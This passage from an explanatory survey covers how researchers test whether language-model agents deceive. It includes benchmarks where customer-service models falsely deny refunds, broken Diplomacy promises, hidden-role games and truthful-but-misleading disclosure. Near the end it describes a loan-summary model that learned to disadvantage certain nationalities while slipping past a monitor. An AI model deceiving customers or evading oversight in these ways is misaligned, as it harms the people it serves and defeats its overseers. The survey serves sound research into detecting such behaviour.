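The informed agents' behavior therefore depended on what the hearers knew, but this version of the game changed several things at once. The hearers pressed the informed agent to identify itself, and a model may be more honest when asked directly. They also acted on its warnings. When the informed agent was honest, at least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 88% of games in the original version, but in only one of 229 in the second. An informed agent might thus have become honest because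 silence no longer worked, because someone asked, or because warnings had become useful. Telling only the informed agent that the others knew, while keeping the others' messages the same, would help separate these explanations.

A third version told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Claude Opus 5's result changed much, from 100% to 76%. The models seemed more sensitive to what the others knew than to what would happen to them. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have treated the deaths as part of a game.

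### Checking that the speaker knew better

Changing the hearer can't show whether the speaker believed its own message. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this by questioning the speaker first. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, puts language models in customer service roles where the company would profit by denying customers what it owes them. Before each conversation, the model receives the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund. Only cases where it answers correctly count towards the deception score.

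The benchmark has 64 cases where the customer is entitled to something and 48 where a refusal is correct. Each case runs with a customer who starts with high, medium or low trust in the agent. Less trusting customers check the policy more often, so the trust level also affects how easily the customer can be fooled. Of the 18 models tested, some rarely made false claims when they had only a business incentive, while others made them in several types of case. An explicit instruction to deceive substantially raised the rate of false claims for most models.

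A model that passes the check may still change its belief during the conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that a prompt meant to make a model lie can instead appear to change what it believes. A model that reads about a company's interests may come to treat a rule it invented as real, and its statement would then be closer to a mistake than to a lie.

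Questioning the speaker afterwards is less reliable. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looks for statements that a model itself considers false, and according to Shkolnikov it does so partly by comparing an answer with a later answer to an easier question. Shkolnikov demonstrates the problem with a guessing game in which two models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Asked later which one they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt had assigned them a secret option, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Without an assigned option, their later answers couldn't reveal an earlier choice, because nothing in the conversation had fixed one.

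A single false answer may also be due to chance. Language models usually pick their words at random from a probability distribution, so a model can give a false answer even when it assigned the true one a higher probability. The probabilities are better evidence of which answer the model favored.

### Promises and hidden roles

Negotiators often tell each other what they will do, and they are honest if they plan to do it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had language models play France in eight games each, and a second model picked out France's promises and checked whether France kept them. The promises the models broke most often were to support another power or join an attack. The study's betrayal rates don't measure how often the models lied, because a player may make a promise sincerely and change its mind when the position changes, and the study also counted failures to act as broken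 promises.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) examines the speaker's incentives. It uses part of CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate how valuable positions are and flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. An incentive to mislead is a reason to investigate, but an honest player may have the same incentive. To test the speaker's intention, we could rewind the game to just before a promise and tell the speaker that its ally has already committed to the move the speaker wanted. If the speaker made the promise only to get that move, it should no longer make it.

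*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that agents in a sustainability game misled their neighbors by declaring false intentions but almost never "backstabbed" them, which the paper describes as the worst kind of lie. One explanation it offers is that the agents feared retaliation. Varying whether the neighbor could retaliate would test this.

Studies of hidden-role games measure deception by its results. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes early experiments with the game Hoodwinked, in which killers played by GPT-4 escaped detection more often than killers played by smaller models. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Among Us, another game with secret impostors, and treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes. Both approaches can show that a message misled someone. But deceiving is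 part of the impostor's role under the rules, and Smith and colleagues doubt whether playing such a role counts as strategic deception.

### Misleading by telling the truth

A speaker can mislead without saying anything false. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for this behavior in language models, draws on research into "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) notes that a speaker can stay consistent with the facts and still mislead by withholding part of the truth.

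*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* analyzes a purer case, in which the speaker truthfully reveals some of its own future moves. In the example described earlier, the cautious player could get 0 or 2 on the left and 1 or 3 on the right. It goes right because the worst outcome there is better, and the other player's best reply happens to give it 3. If the other player first promises to choose the outcome worth 2 on the left, the cautious player goes left. The promise raises the cautious player's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers its actual payoff from 3 to 2.

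The promise is true and the speaker keeps it. The speaker harms the hearer by leaving out that it would also have chosen the better outcome on the right. If the speaker had disclosed both moves, the hearer would have compared 2 with 3 and gone right. The speaker clearly intends to make the hearer go left, but it causes no new false belief. The hearer was already worried about getting 1 on the right, and the speaker does not correct that worry. This is hard to call deception under the 2023 definition, but the broader definition in *Four Bridges* would include it.

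*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* proves that such steering takes few disclosures. If each player makes n moves with two options at each, the speaker needs at most n disclosures to reach any outcome that this method can reach. With ten moves each, the game has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 endings, but ten disclosures are enough. The method can't reach every ending; in an example with 16 endings, worth 0 to 15 to the cautious player from left to right, it can reach only those worth 10, 11, 14 and 15. The theorem also assumes that the hearer considers only the worst case and draws no conclusions from what the speaker left out, whereas a more suspicious hearer would ask why the speaker had described only one side.

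### Can a program intend anything?

Some researchers leave intention out of the definition. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception as misrepresenting the truth in a way that can change the recipient's behavior, usually to the deceiver's benefit. It leaves out intention because researchers still disagree about whether the concept is useful for language models. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) also counts false beliefs that nobody meant to cause, which it acknowledges is broader than the ordinary meaning. Under these definitions, the repeater deceives its buyers too. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect buyers, since they lose 15 on a faulty part whether or not the message was meant to mislead them.

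Intention matters more for predicting what the speaker will do next. If a website bans the phrase "this part is sound", a seller who used it to deceive will look for another way to convince buyers, whereas one who was only repeating it has no reason to. Smith and colleagues make a similar argument about testing AI systems. Developers can measure habitual flattery and train it away, but a system that deceives strategically might try to defeat the measurement.

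They count a system as having a belief or intention to the extent that treating it as having one helps to predict what it does. But we can usually infer a belief from an action only if we know the goal. A dog probably wants food or a walk, but it is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. In a plain conversation, the model only talks, so there may be no action to compare with its words. Agents that buy, sell or edit files give better evidence, such as when a seller decides whether to use its own part.

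Ward and colleagues offer a behavioral version of their test, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. This version requires no access to the agent's beliefs or goals. They prove that it agrees with the original definition if the agent always chooses the best policy once the outcome is fixed, and switches only when it strictly gains by switching. They argue that GPT-4 approximately meets these conditions. Shkolnikov's results are a reason for caution, because an agent simply pursuing a goal should not become so much less sensitive to Amy's knowledge when the question is reversed.

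A message can be meant to mislead even if the goal came from someone else, just as a person hired to lie is still lying. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows for a goal supplied from outside and treats its origin as a separate question. This bears on a further objection, that the models' goal may not have been their own. Shkolnikov found that giving the models a reason to conceal the tip was much less effective than also telling them how, which increased their preference for concealment by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

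### Rewarded for misleading

Training can produce misleading messages even if the speaker never predicts what anyone will believe. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model trained to summarize loan applications for another copy of the model, which decided on the loans. The training data rewarded favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants more critically, and the monitor didn't catch this. The model might have planned to fool the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely learned a reflex, because the task was so narrow.

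They suggest a test based on a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly skeptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. The repeater behaves similarly. Suppose it values the message at 9 and silence at 0, and is still learning at the rate used in the pricing experiments, 0.15. Once it meets buyers who can see the fault, each message loses 1. Its estimate after n messages is −1 + 10 × 0.85ⁿ, which first drops below zero at n = 15. The liar stops as soon as it learns what the buyers can see. The first message after the change is therefore the most informative, because both sellers are eventually silent.

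But a reflex can also depend on the hearer. If training includes both undecided and convinced buyers, and the seller can tell them apart, it can learn a separate value for each case. It will then send the message only to undecided buyers and pass the intention test, without any model of what a buyer believes. Under the behavioral definition, this seller intends to convince them. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites an older view in psychology on which the seller would not be deceiving anyone, because deception requires treating the other person's false belief as a step in one's own plan.

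We can find out which kind of seller we have by letting the buyer become convinced in a way that never occurred in training, such as by overhearing the seller talk to another customer. A seller that tracks buyers' beliefs should stay silent, while one that learned only to recognize particular signs will probably send the message. If the seller is a neural network, we can also look for its estimate of the buyer's belief, edit it and see whether the message changes.
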